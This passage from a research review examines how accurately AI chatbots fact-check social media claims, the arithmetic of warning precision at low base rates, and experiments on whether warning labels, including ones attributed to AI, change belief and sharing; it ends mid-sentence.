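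NPR marked strictly, counting muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. But every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have had a perfect score. Ten leading chatbots did worse in an earlier NewsGuard audit, repeating false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard tested different chatbots with different questions, so their results don't establish that chatbots have improved.

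Stronger models still depend on the evidence they retrieve. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims. It was right 81% of the time when given only the claim, but only 38% of the time when also given poor evidence from a search. The 81% probably depends a lot on what the model had learned about these claims in training, which would not help with a rumour that started this morning.

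A system's score on one set of claims also predicts little about its score on another. One system outperformed the others on claims that experts had written about biomedical research, scoring 0.70 on a measure that averages performance across the possible verdicts. It scored 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

### How reliable is the answer key?

These tests mostly treat professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth. Established fact-checkers rarely publish contradictory verdicts. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes and found 749 claims that both had examined. The two sites rated 228 of these claims differently, but after adjusting for differences between the rating scales, the researchers found only one real conflict.

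Agreement is much lower when fact-checkers can't choose the claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts that X users had asked chatbots about. The professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, barely more often than X's built-in chatbot, Grok, agreed with them. Agreement is probably lower because fact-checking organisations publish on claims that evidence can settle, while users also ask about vague posts, half-truths and predictions.

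Agreement between experts can be modest even under detailed rules. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged individual claims from chatbots' answers about politics. They were to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts in the same project reached 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited.

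Wilde and colleagues also reviewed more than 200 cases in which their AI judge had said "false" and the experts "true". In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. If that held elsewhere, a program that appeared to flag 10% of true claims wrongly would be clearly mistaken on only about 4%. But the 60% includes ambiguous claims that the experts marked "true" because the rule required it, and a "false" label on those is still a bad label.

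The choice of claims also distorts the results. Fact-checkers look for statements that are prominent, suspicious or interesting to their readers, and they disagree about which ones qualify. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a collection of 880 sentences from US presidential debates, only one of which all nine sources considered worth checking. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that just 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim "true" or "mostly true".

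So a test built on these archives contains few true claims, and those sounded doubtful enough for a journalist to investigate. Journalists don't fact-check everyday claims, such as a post saying that a shop is closed on Sunday. The software probably flags a larger share of true claims in such a test than it would in a feed, but nobody knows how much larger.

Another uncertainty is that some fact-checkers rate claims on a scale, while a platform either shows a warning or doesn't. PolitiFact had rated 30% of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test "half true" or "mostly false". Whether a warning on one of those claims is correct depends on how false the operator thinks a claim must be to need one.

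### Where the mistakes cluster

The software's best-known weakness is breaking news. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) describes Grok's false claim that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor who studies warning labels, told Glauser that models have no body of information about current events. Live search fills part of that gap if reliable pages exist. NPR describes a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

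Images are difficult because the verdict on a picture can differ from the verdict on the claim posted with it. In Caulfield's overnight test on 82 photos from X, one post showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said that the brace had caused his death. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark that some AI tools put in their images. Caulfield checked for it by hand, which took about thirty seconds, and found that someone had made or edited the image with AI. But Kennedy did wear a brace, and a published review of his medical records describes its role in his death as disputed. A label reading "AI-generated" would have been correct, but readers would have learned nothing from it about the claim.

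Other results in that test were impressive. By matching a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall, the agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress to a 2023 film-set photograph that showed him in a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar photos, a practice Caulfield considers normal and valuable. Caulfield had tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples beforehand. Even with a perfect score on 82 items, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 3.6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

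Voting rules are hard to get right because they are local, they change, and outdated pages stay online. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study that tested seven AI products before the US midterms, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

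In November, NPR reported on a nonprofit's study of AI chatbots' answers to questions. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes mistakes including Claude's list of registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district, which were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version. The chatbots were answering questions, not checking posts, but a fact-checking program that has the wrong deadline would put a warning on a post that gives the right one.

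Two other reviews reported higher error rates, though they counted differently. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48% in 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Forum AI, the organisation behind NewsBench, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). An answer contains many claims, so the error rate per claim is much lower. If a typical answer made ten claims and the errors were independent, about 4% of the claims would be wrong.

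Performance in other languages is less well documented. In the midterms study, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 1,913 Japanese claims taken from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details, so their overall scores overstated how well they checked the claims that mattered most. They also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in long or multiple sources. The test had no English version, so it can't show how much of the difficulty was due to the language.

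### Why most warnings could be wrong

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 claims, of which 2%, or 200, are false. It recognises 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones:

| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 warnings are correct, a precision of about 16%. The other 980 are false positives, true claims that the classifier marked as false. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because the classifier is 90% accurate, while a program that never warned anyone would be 98% accurate.

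The general formula is

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of claims that are false), d is the share of false claims that the classifier catches, and f is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. When b is small, f matters far more than d. Catching every false claim would raise precision only from 16% to 17%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 180 false claims, the classifier could make only 20 false positives among 9,800 true claims, so f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%.

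At the rates Chuai and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 mini, the software would give about 185 correct warnings and 4,684 wrong ones, a precision of 4%. Precision would be higher on a real feed, where most true claims are easier to judge than PolitiFact's. But those easier claims would have to bring the false-positive rate down from 48% to close to 0.2%.

The base rate also makes a large difference to precision. In Science Feedback's European survey, 15% of widely viewed Facebook posts on contested topics such as migration or vaccines were false or misleading. At that rate, the same 90% classifier would have a precision of 61%. An operator could therefore improve precision considerably by checking only posts on such topics, but would miss false claims about everything else.

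A false-positive rate of 0.2% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a tester would need to run the classifier on about 1,500 true claims, drawn at random from a real feed, with no false positives. DeVerna and colleagues' sample had 639 claims rated "true", all picked by journalists.

### What higher precision costs

An operator can raise the confidence threshold, check only posts that users have questioned, or have people review the flags. The table shows each method applied to the same 10,000 claims, using assumed figures rather than measured ones. In this illustration, the stricter threshold catches half of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, users question 80 of the false claims and 80 true ones, and reviewers are right 95% of the time.

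| Method | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Precision | False claims missed | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on every flag | 180 | 980 | 16% | 20 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 98 | 51% | 100 | 0 |
| Only posts that users question | 72 | 8 | 90% | 128 | 0 |
| Review every flag | 171 | 49 | 78% | 29 | 1,160 |
| Stricter threshold, then review | 95 | 5 | 95% | 105 | 198 |

A stricter threshold doesn't slow the software down, but it works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. The evidence is discouraging. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "not enough information", but the models still chose a grade for about 90% of claims, often even when the summaries did not include the matching article. Xu's panel of models, described in the previous section, was 96% confident in verdicts that ignored half the evidence.

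Checking posts only after users question them raises the base rate of false claims. Wack and Warren sampled requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true, so roughly half of what people doubt may be false, though some of Grok's verdicts will be wrong. True claims that people doubt are probably also harder to recognise as true than other true claims. If the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of them, precision in this row would fall from 90% to 75%. Nobody knows what share of false claims users question, and a false post can spread freely until someone questions it.

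Human review gives the best combination of precision and coverage, but it is slow and expensive. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing all 1,160 would take 193 hours, and reviewing the 198 left by a stricter threshold would take 33. A platform with ten million checkable claims a day would need about 4,000 full-time reviewers even with the stricter threshold, so it could review only posts that many people were seeing. The assumption that reviewers are right 95% of the time is generous, given how often the three hired fact-checkers disagreed.

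Martel suggests dividing the work by type of claim, with the AI passing breaking news and anything else it can't easily verify to people. That would remove many of the worst errors. It would also send the newest claims back to the process that took a median of four days in the 2022 midterms, leaving the software with mostly familiar ones. The software could still do a lot of good, since old rumours return constantly, but it would lose much of its advantage in speed.

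How much precision is enough depends on how much harm the mistakes do. If a correct warning does an amount of good B and a wrong one does an amount of harm C, the warnings do more good than harm when precision is above C / (B + C). Wrong verdicts do cause harm. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found that people adjust their trust in a headline even when a chatbot's verdict on it is mistaken. If a wrong "false" label does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, precision has to exceed 90%, and in the table only the stricter threshold with human review achieves that. A short note that adds figures and links without calling the post false probably does less harm when it is mistaken. If a bad note did only as much harm as a good one did good, precision just above 50% would be enough, and the stricter threshold without human review would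 barely reach it.

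## Do warning labels change what people believe and share?

Correct warnings change what people believe and share, provided people read them. In survey experiments, labels have reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them by about a quarter on average, and by less among people who distrust fact-checkers. The effects look smaller on real platforms. The most careful field study found that professional fact-checking cut the circulation of false stories on Facebook by about 8%, and part of that drop may have come from Facebook showing the posts to fewer people.

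### The standard experiment

Researchers usually recruit people online and show them a series of posts, some true and some false. A randomly chosen half see warning labels on most of the false posts, while the rest see the same posts without labels. Participants rate how accurate each post is, or how willing they would be to share it. Because chance decides who sees the labels, if that group gives the false posts clearly lower ratings, the labels are almost certainly the reason.

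In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments on warning labels, with 14,133 participants. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that all the participants lived in the United States and that each saw 12, 24 or 36 headlines. In ten experiments they rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they rated how willing they were to share them. The labels, which resembled Facebook's, reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Rand has received gifts from Meta and Google for other research.

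Both figures are relative reductions, so the number of people a label dissuades depends on how many would have believed the post without it. Suppose 40 of 100 readers would have believed a false post. A 27.6% reduction leaves 29 believers, 11 fewer than without the label. If only 10 would have believed the post because its claim was outlandish, the same reduction would dissuade about three. (Participants gave ratings, not yes-or-no answers, so counting believers is a simplification.) If the readers in the first case also believed 70% of true posts, with or without labels on the false ones, discernment would rise from 30 points to 41. But belief in true posts may also fall. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, cites an experiment in which three measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

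Martel and Rand were mainly interested in people who distrust fact-checkers. They first gave 1,000 people an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers. According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Republicans scored lower than Democrats, and Republicans who knew more about how news is produced or did better on a reasoning test scored lower still. American conservatives are also more likely to see and share misinformation, so labels that worked only on people who trust fact-checkers would miss many of the people who need them.

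Among the most distrustful participants, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. If 60 of 100 distrustful readers would have believed a post without a label, about 52 would still believe it with one. *I don't trust them* (2024), an online study of how 655 people viewed different fact-checking bodies, also found that a label appeared to affect what participants were willing to share.

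### How consistent the effect is

Reviews agree that labels help on average but disagree on how much. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concluded that labels generally work across party lines, and that how much they help depends on how the platform implements them and what the labelled post says.

In *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, pooled 18 studies from 10 publications to estimate the benefit of labels. It used a measure called Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings vary). This lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales.

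The last column of the table converts each g into the percentage of the unlabelled group who would be less sceptical than a typical person who saw labels, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. If labels had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| Studies pooled | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Less sceptical than a typical labelled reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies of labels | 0.72 | 0.38 to 1.05 | 76% |
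| Political misinformation | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 64% |
| Text with a warning sign | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 59% |

The overall average poorly predicts the effect of any particular label, because individual results ranged from 0.09 to 2.88. The lower averages for the two narrower groups are a safer guide, since results within those groups were much more consistent and the groups are closer to what a platform would show on a political post. Even these averages may be too high, because the panel found signs that small studies with large effects were overrepresented. Nearly all the studies used American participants.

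The panel found only two qualifying studies on sharing, and their combined result was not statistically significant. Martel and Rand's eleven sharing experiments therefore added a lot to the evidence.

A newer synthesis by the panel covers misinformation produced by generative AI and draws on 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels modestly reduced how credible people found such material, but the effects varied too widely for labels to be relied on alone. *Belief in False Information* (Walke and Nürnberger, 2026) lists 13 results suggesting that people believe false information more when it has no label. Its method classifies findings by how many studies agree, regardless of how large the effects are.

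Some experiments have found that labels have little or no effect. Zhang, a journalism researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two types of Twitter label on a false post about immigration. Neither directly affected how credible people found the post or whether they intended to share it. According to the title of a 2022 paper that Martel and Rand cite, Twitter's "disputed" tags may not reduce belief in fake news, and reduce intentions to share it only among Democrats and independents.

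### Wording, explanations, screens and timing

Vague wording may partly explain why Twitter's labels failed. "Disputed" means that someone disagrees with the claim, which is true of most political claims, accurate or not. But the experiments on Twitter and Facebook labels differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording.

The evidence for adding an explanation to the label is better. *Reducing Misinformation Credibility* (Mena, 2025) found in an online experiment that explanations may make labels more effective on false posts that seem highly credible. In the panel's 2023 analysis, labels that gave facts had more uniform effects than labels that only rejected the claim. An LLM can write an explanation for every label, but a persuasive explanation of a mistaken verdict would presumably make the mistake worse.

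A warning label can't inform people who overlook it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites work by Kaiser and colleagues that compared contextual warnings, which appear beside the content, with interstitial warnings, which cover it until the reader clicks. Participants routinely ignored the contextual warnings, but they noticed the interstitial ones and often looked for other sources.

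A click-through screen also makes sharing more work. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) reports an experiment with French Facebook users during the 2019 European election campaign. Participants saw false statements by a far-right populist party and could share them on their own Facebook pages. Each additional click needed to share a statement substantially reduced sharing. An operator could therefore reduce a post's spread without convincing anyone it was false, and a screen placed on a true post by mistake would also reduce its spread.

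Researchers disagree about the best time to correct a claim. The panel's newer synthesis found that corrections reduced belief in AI-generated misinformation most consistently when people received them before the misinformation. But in an experiment that Martel and Rand cite, *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), people saw "true" and "false" tags before, during or after reading each headline, and those who saw the tags afterwards were best at telling true headlines from false ones a week later. A warning beforehand may make people more careful with new material, while a correction may be easier to remember after they have formed an impression.

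Platforms can't easily use either result, because warning people beforehand requires anticipating the claim, and people who have scrolled on may never see a verdict shown afterwards. Most experiments have tested a compromise, a label that appears with the post.

### Belief, reputation or a pause

Warning labels probably reduce sharing partly because readers decide that the claim is false and don't want to spread it, but belief and sharing do not always change together. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people warnings attributed to the platform, other users, AI or fact-checkers. All four reduced trust in false information, but warnings attributed to other users did not significantly reduce willingness to share it.

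Among people who distrust fact-checkers, warning labels seem to retain more of their effect on sharing than on belief. In Martel and Rand's results, the effect on belief among the most distrustful was just under half the average, while the effect on sharing was about two thirds of the average. An earlier analysis in Martel (2023), a master's thesis, found that trust in fact-checkers affected how much labels changed belief, but found no evidence that it affected how much they changed sharing. Some people apparently still believe a labelled post but become less willing to share it.

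People's fear for their reputation could explain this. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites research showing that sharing false news can damage a person's standing, and sharing something already marked as false may look worse. Even people who think the fact-checkers are wrong may not want to argue about it with friends.

Labels may also work by interrupting a habit. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites several studies in which subtle reminders to think about accuracy made people more discerning in judging and sharing posts. These reminders give no information about whether a particular claim is true. Henry and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Sharing fell by about 45% both among participants who were shown a fact-check and among those who could choose whether to view it. Unless nearly everyone with a choice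 opened the fact-check, the offer itself must have made some people hesitate.

These explanations make different predictions, so experiments could separate them:

| Explanation | Useful comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Readers stop believing the claim | People who changed their minds and people who didn't | Sharing falls only among those who changed their minds |
| Readers fear for their reputation | Public posts and private messages | Sharing falls more in public, even among people who still believe the claim |
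| Readers pause | A warning screen and a neutral screen that takes as long to dismiss | The neutral screen reduces sharing almost as much |

The reason warning labels reduce sharing affects whether a platform needs a classifier to judge whether claims are true. If labels work mostly by making users pause, a platform could get most of the reduction by adding a click before every share, without judging any claims, though true posts would spread less too. If labels work mostly by changing what users believe, the verdict and the explanation would be worth producing.

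Martel and Rand also suggest why people who distrust fact-checkers might believe them anyway. Some may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to how they choose which claims to check. Others may reread a labelled headline and spot problems for themselves. Some Republicans may exaggerate their distrust in surveys because party leaders have criticised fact-checkers. In that case, the distrustful group would include people who trust fact-checkers more than they admit, and the label's effect on those who sincerely distrust them would be smaller than 12.9%.

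### From surveys to real feeds

A survey is an easy test for a label because participants are there to look at headlines, and they answer questions about each one shortly after seeing it. People scrolling through a feed have other things to look at. In the earlier example, if only 30% of them noticed the label, the number of believers would fall from 40 to about 37 instead of 29.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) points out that studies of professional labels measure belief and willingness to share by asking people. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) argue in *From TikTok to Telegram* that most tests of measures against misinformation assume ideal conditions, whereas real systems sometimes flag the wrong posts.

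Realistic experiments don't always find smaller effects. Henry and colleagues' participants could share on their own Facebook pages, and the 45% reduction was larger than the average in Martel and Rand's surveys. But these participants saw a fact-check, which gives readers much more information than a short label. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a research summary by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes an experiment on COVID-19 hoaxes in which different kinds of content competed for participants' attention, as they would in a feed. Accuracy improved by 0.62 points on a five-point scale among people who saw corrections, and fell by 0.13 among those who saw only the hoaxes. These results suggest that relying on people's stated intentions may be less of a problem than whether they notice the label.

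The best field evidence comes from Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with Agence France-Presse (AFP), which checks posts for Facebook. According to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, one of the researchers worked there as a fact-checker for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded 944 false stories that the team considered. AFP checked some of these stories, and the rest served as the comparison group.

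The researchers used difference-in-differences. Suppose a story gets 1,000 shares in the week before AFP checks it and 600 in the week after. Interest in most stories fades anyway, so the drop of 400 is weak evidence that the fact-check reduced sharing. But if similar unchecked stories fell from 1,000 shares to 650 over the same period, the checked story probably would have too without the fact-check. The estimated effect of the fact-check is therefore 50 fewer shares, or about 8% of 650.

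Cagé and colleagues estimated a reduction of about that size. It came entirely from stories that AFP rated "False", and milder ratings had no visible effect on circulation. This suggests that labels may do little to slow claims that are misleading but not false, such as George Osborne's statement about household income.

The 8% estimate has two main weaknesses. First, AFP skipped some stories for lack of time, which makes for a fair comparison, but others because it couldn't find definitive evidence. Stories that are easy to disprove may fade faster with or without a fact-check. Second, the estimate covers Facebook's whole programme, so the label's share of it is unknown. Facebook also used "False" ratings as a signal to show posts to fewer people, and it hasn't disclosed exactly how. Indicator, whose writer helped launch Meta's programme in 2016, reports that some of the reduction may come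 from users' own behaviour.

Late labelling may also help explain why the figure is so much lower than the 25% found in surveys. If 79% of the posts came before the first fact-check, as with the rumours from the 2022 midterms, a label that cut all later sharing by 25% would reduce the total by only about 5%. Faster software could therefore reduce sharing more, even if its labels were no more convincing.

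Fact-checks also affected the people who had posted the stories. Deletions of posts more than doubled after AFP published a fact-check, and users whose posts appeared in checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. Chuai and colleagues detected no such change among users corrected by Community Notes. In *From moderation to chaos*, Cazzamatta (2026) examined 2,053 articles in which 16 of Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America had debunked a claim. Most of the false content was still online, with or without a label. About 30% had disappeared, but nobody outside Meta could tell whether Facebook or the original posters had removed it.

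Platforms' own figures are higher. According to Maldita.es, which takes part in Meta's programme, Meta reports that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when a warning tells them fact-checkers have found it false. TikTok reported about 31% for its "unverified content" warning in the first half of 2025. These figures have no comparison group. If, for example, 40% of people would abandon a share whenever an extra screen interrupted them, the content of Meta's warning would account for only 13 of the 53 percentage points.

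Meta has said that 95% of people do not click through to view a post with a fact-check label, according to *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU*, published by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. That figure doesn't show whether labels deter people, because people scroll past most posts with or without labels. Meta could measure the effect of labels on sharing by withholding them from a random sample of users and comparing what those users share with what others share.

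The evidence from Twitter is weaker. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes a study by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, who found that the platform's labels did not change overall interaction with posts, although well-explained labels could reduce it. This fits the experiments on explanations and suggests that a platform could label many posts with little effect.

### How long effects last, and whether corrections backfire

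Most evidence on lasting effects comes from fact-checks longer than a label. Maldita.es describes 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which reading a fact-check reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The reductions lasted more than two weeks. The effect of a brief glance at a label probably fades sooner, though people may see the label again if the claim keeps returning to their feed.

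People who accept a correction may still draw conclusions from the false claim, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". For example, someone might accept that essential oils do not cure cancer but still come away thinking that doctors ignore natural remedies. Researchers who ask only whether the original claim is accurate would count that person as fully corrected.

The fear that corrections backfire, making people believe a false claim more strongly, goes back to a 2010 experiment about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Later research did not replicate the effect, according to Maldita.es, a fact-checking organisation with an interest in that conclusion. But Martel and Rand also saw no sign of backfire, even among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least and were furthest to the right.

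Public corrections can still make people behave worse. *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking*, a 2021 field experiment on Twitter, found that users who had posted false political news shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content after another user corrected them. Being contradicted by a stranger in front of one's followers may feel like an attack. A platform label is less personal, which may be one reason Facebook users in the AFP study became less likely to share misinformation after a fact-check.

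## Do people heed a warning that comes from a machine?

On average, people heed a warning from AI about as much as one from professional fact-checkers, and people who distrust news organisations may heed it more. People also tend to follow AI verdicts that are wrong. A chatbot's political leaning makes little difference when people merely notice it, but ChatGPT became 28% less persuasive when researchers told people it was biased against their party.

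### The same warning from different sources

NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) describes a study in which Yaqub and colleagues tested whether the source of a warning matters. About 1,500 US residents saw 12 headlines and said whether they would share each story with friends. The false and satirical headlines had a warning in red underneath, and the warnings were similar except for their supposed source. One version read "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news", and another read "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news". A third named major news outlets, and a fourth named a majority of Americans.

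The table shows how much each warning reduced the number of false or satirical headlines that people intended to share:

| Source of the warning | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 43% | 61% | 40% | 19% |
| News media | 25% | 36% | 29% | 4.5% |
| The public | 22% | 37% | 17% | 6.7% |
| AI | 22% | 40% | 16% | 8.1% increase |

Warnings from fact-checkers worked best in every political group. The increase among Republicans who saw the AI warning surprised the researchers, but it may be due to chance. With 1,500 people divided by warning and by party, probably only about 100 Republicans saw the AI warning.

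Horne ran a similar experiment in May 2023, with the 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users mentioned in the previous section. Each participant saw eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the warnings lowered the ratings of false posts by these amounts:

| Source of the warning | Trust | Willingness to share |
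|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| The platform | 0.100 | 0.069 |

AI ranked first on trust, but its lead was small. After Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, AI did not score significantly higher than any other source.

The source of a warning mattered much more to people who distrusted news organisations, who made up at least half of the sample. In this group, AI warnings lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for warnings from fact-checkers and 0.20 for warnings from other users. Warnings from the platform had no significant effect. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". Among people who trusted news organisations more, AI warnings worked no better than warnings from other sources.

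### Why the experiments disagree

Horne points out that Yaqub and colleagues measured only sharing, whereas AI's advantage in the later experiment was in trust. That explains part of the conflict, but not why fact-checkers were nearly twice as effective as AI at deterring sharing in 2020 and only about as effective in 2023.

One likely reason is that Horne's participants were willing to share almost nothing. Without warnings, their average score for sharing false posts was −3.26 on a scale that ended at −4, which left little room for one source's warnings to reduce sharing more than another's. Horne also asked about trust just before asking about sharing, which may have made everyone more cautious. The wording in 2020 probably also helped the fact-checkers, since "multiple fact-checking journalists" suggests that several people investigated the story, while "computer algorithms" could mean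 a crude filter.

By May 2023, ChatGPT had also been public for six months, and many participants would have seen software discuss a news story intelligently, but some earlier experiments suggest that this isn't the main explanation. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles in the United States and Britain, in which AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did. This result also supports Horne's distinction between believing a story and sharing it.

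The Colorado result is harder to reconcile with Horne's finding about distrust. AI's advantage appeared mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about the same to AI and human fact-checkers and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Distrust of the news media is common among American conservatives, so one might have expected AI's advantage to appear mainly among them. But many liberals also distrust the media, and in Horne's mostly liberal sample, political leaning did not significantly change which warnings worked.

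Newer experiments have found no clear advantage in attributing fact-checks to AI. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) tested fact-checks of social media posts attacking news outlets, with 526 participants. Attributing the fact-check to AI didn't make it more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) found that 480 participants rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones, but rated fact-checks by people and AI working together more highly. An operator whose staff review the software's flags could truthfully describe its warnings as the work of both people and AI.

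### Why people think machines are objective

Psychologists call the belief that machines are objective and precise the "machine heuristic". This mental shortcut lets readers accept a verdict without examining the evidence, because they assume a computer has no opinions or career interests. In a negative version of the heuristic, people assume that a machine lacks human judgement.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a Penn State experiment that tested both beliefs with 291 US adults. Participants saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact-checks attributed either to AI or to people. Some fact-checks cited information that contradicted the post, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no explanation.

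Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. According to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Penn State's article on the study by McVerry (2026), they trusted AI more to spot red flags in a post, and people more to piece together evidence or interpret complicated situations. The positive and negative beliefs about machines roughly cancelled out. This could help explain why experiments disagree, since small differences in wording or topic may bring one belief or the other to mind. However, with only about 145 people per source, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

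These beliefs describe the older classifiers, which judged posts by their wording, better than they describe today's LLM agents. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told McVerry that AI can be much better than humans at sifting evidence from many sources, "despite what people think".

Liao and colleagues found that participants understood explanations based on evidence better than explanations based on wording, but the evidence also made them more likely to think that a machine lacks human judgement. Showing the evidence in a warning still seems better, because readers can follow a link and check it, whereas a remark about odd phrasing is little help in judging whether the claim is true.

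If people see machines as neutral, AI verdicts should be less divisive than verdicts from institutions. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found some support for this among 1,000 participants who each rated 21 political headlines. Some saw media-bias ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning, and others saw ChatGPT's assessment of the headline's accuracy. The Ground News ratings persuaded participants when the headline suited their politics, but participants discounted them when it didn't. ChatGPT's influence depended less on participants' politics. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a rating of political bias is more likely to provoke a political reaction than a verdict on accuracy. Politics also affected responses to ChatGPT, with liberals reacting most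 strongly when it called a headline inaccurate.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

He and colleagues tested what happens when an AI fact-checker has noticeable political leanings. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other had right-leaning outlets and principles. Both had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cite at least three sources, and include a fact-checking source such as Snopes if possible. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart, but the researchers did not tell them the chatbots were designed to lean either way.

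Altogether, 705 Americans took part in two studies. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. In one study, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the other, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. Average trust changed as follows:

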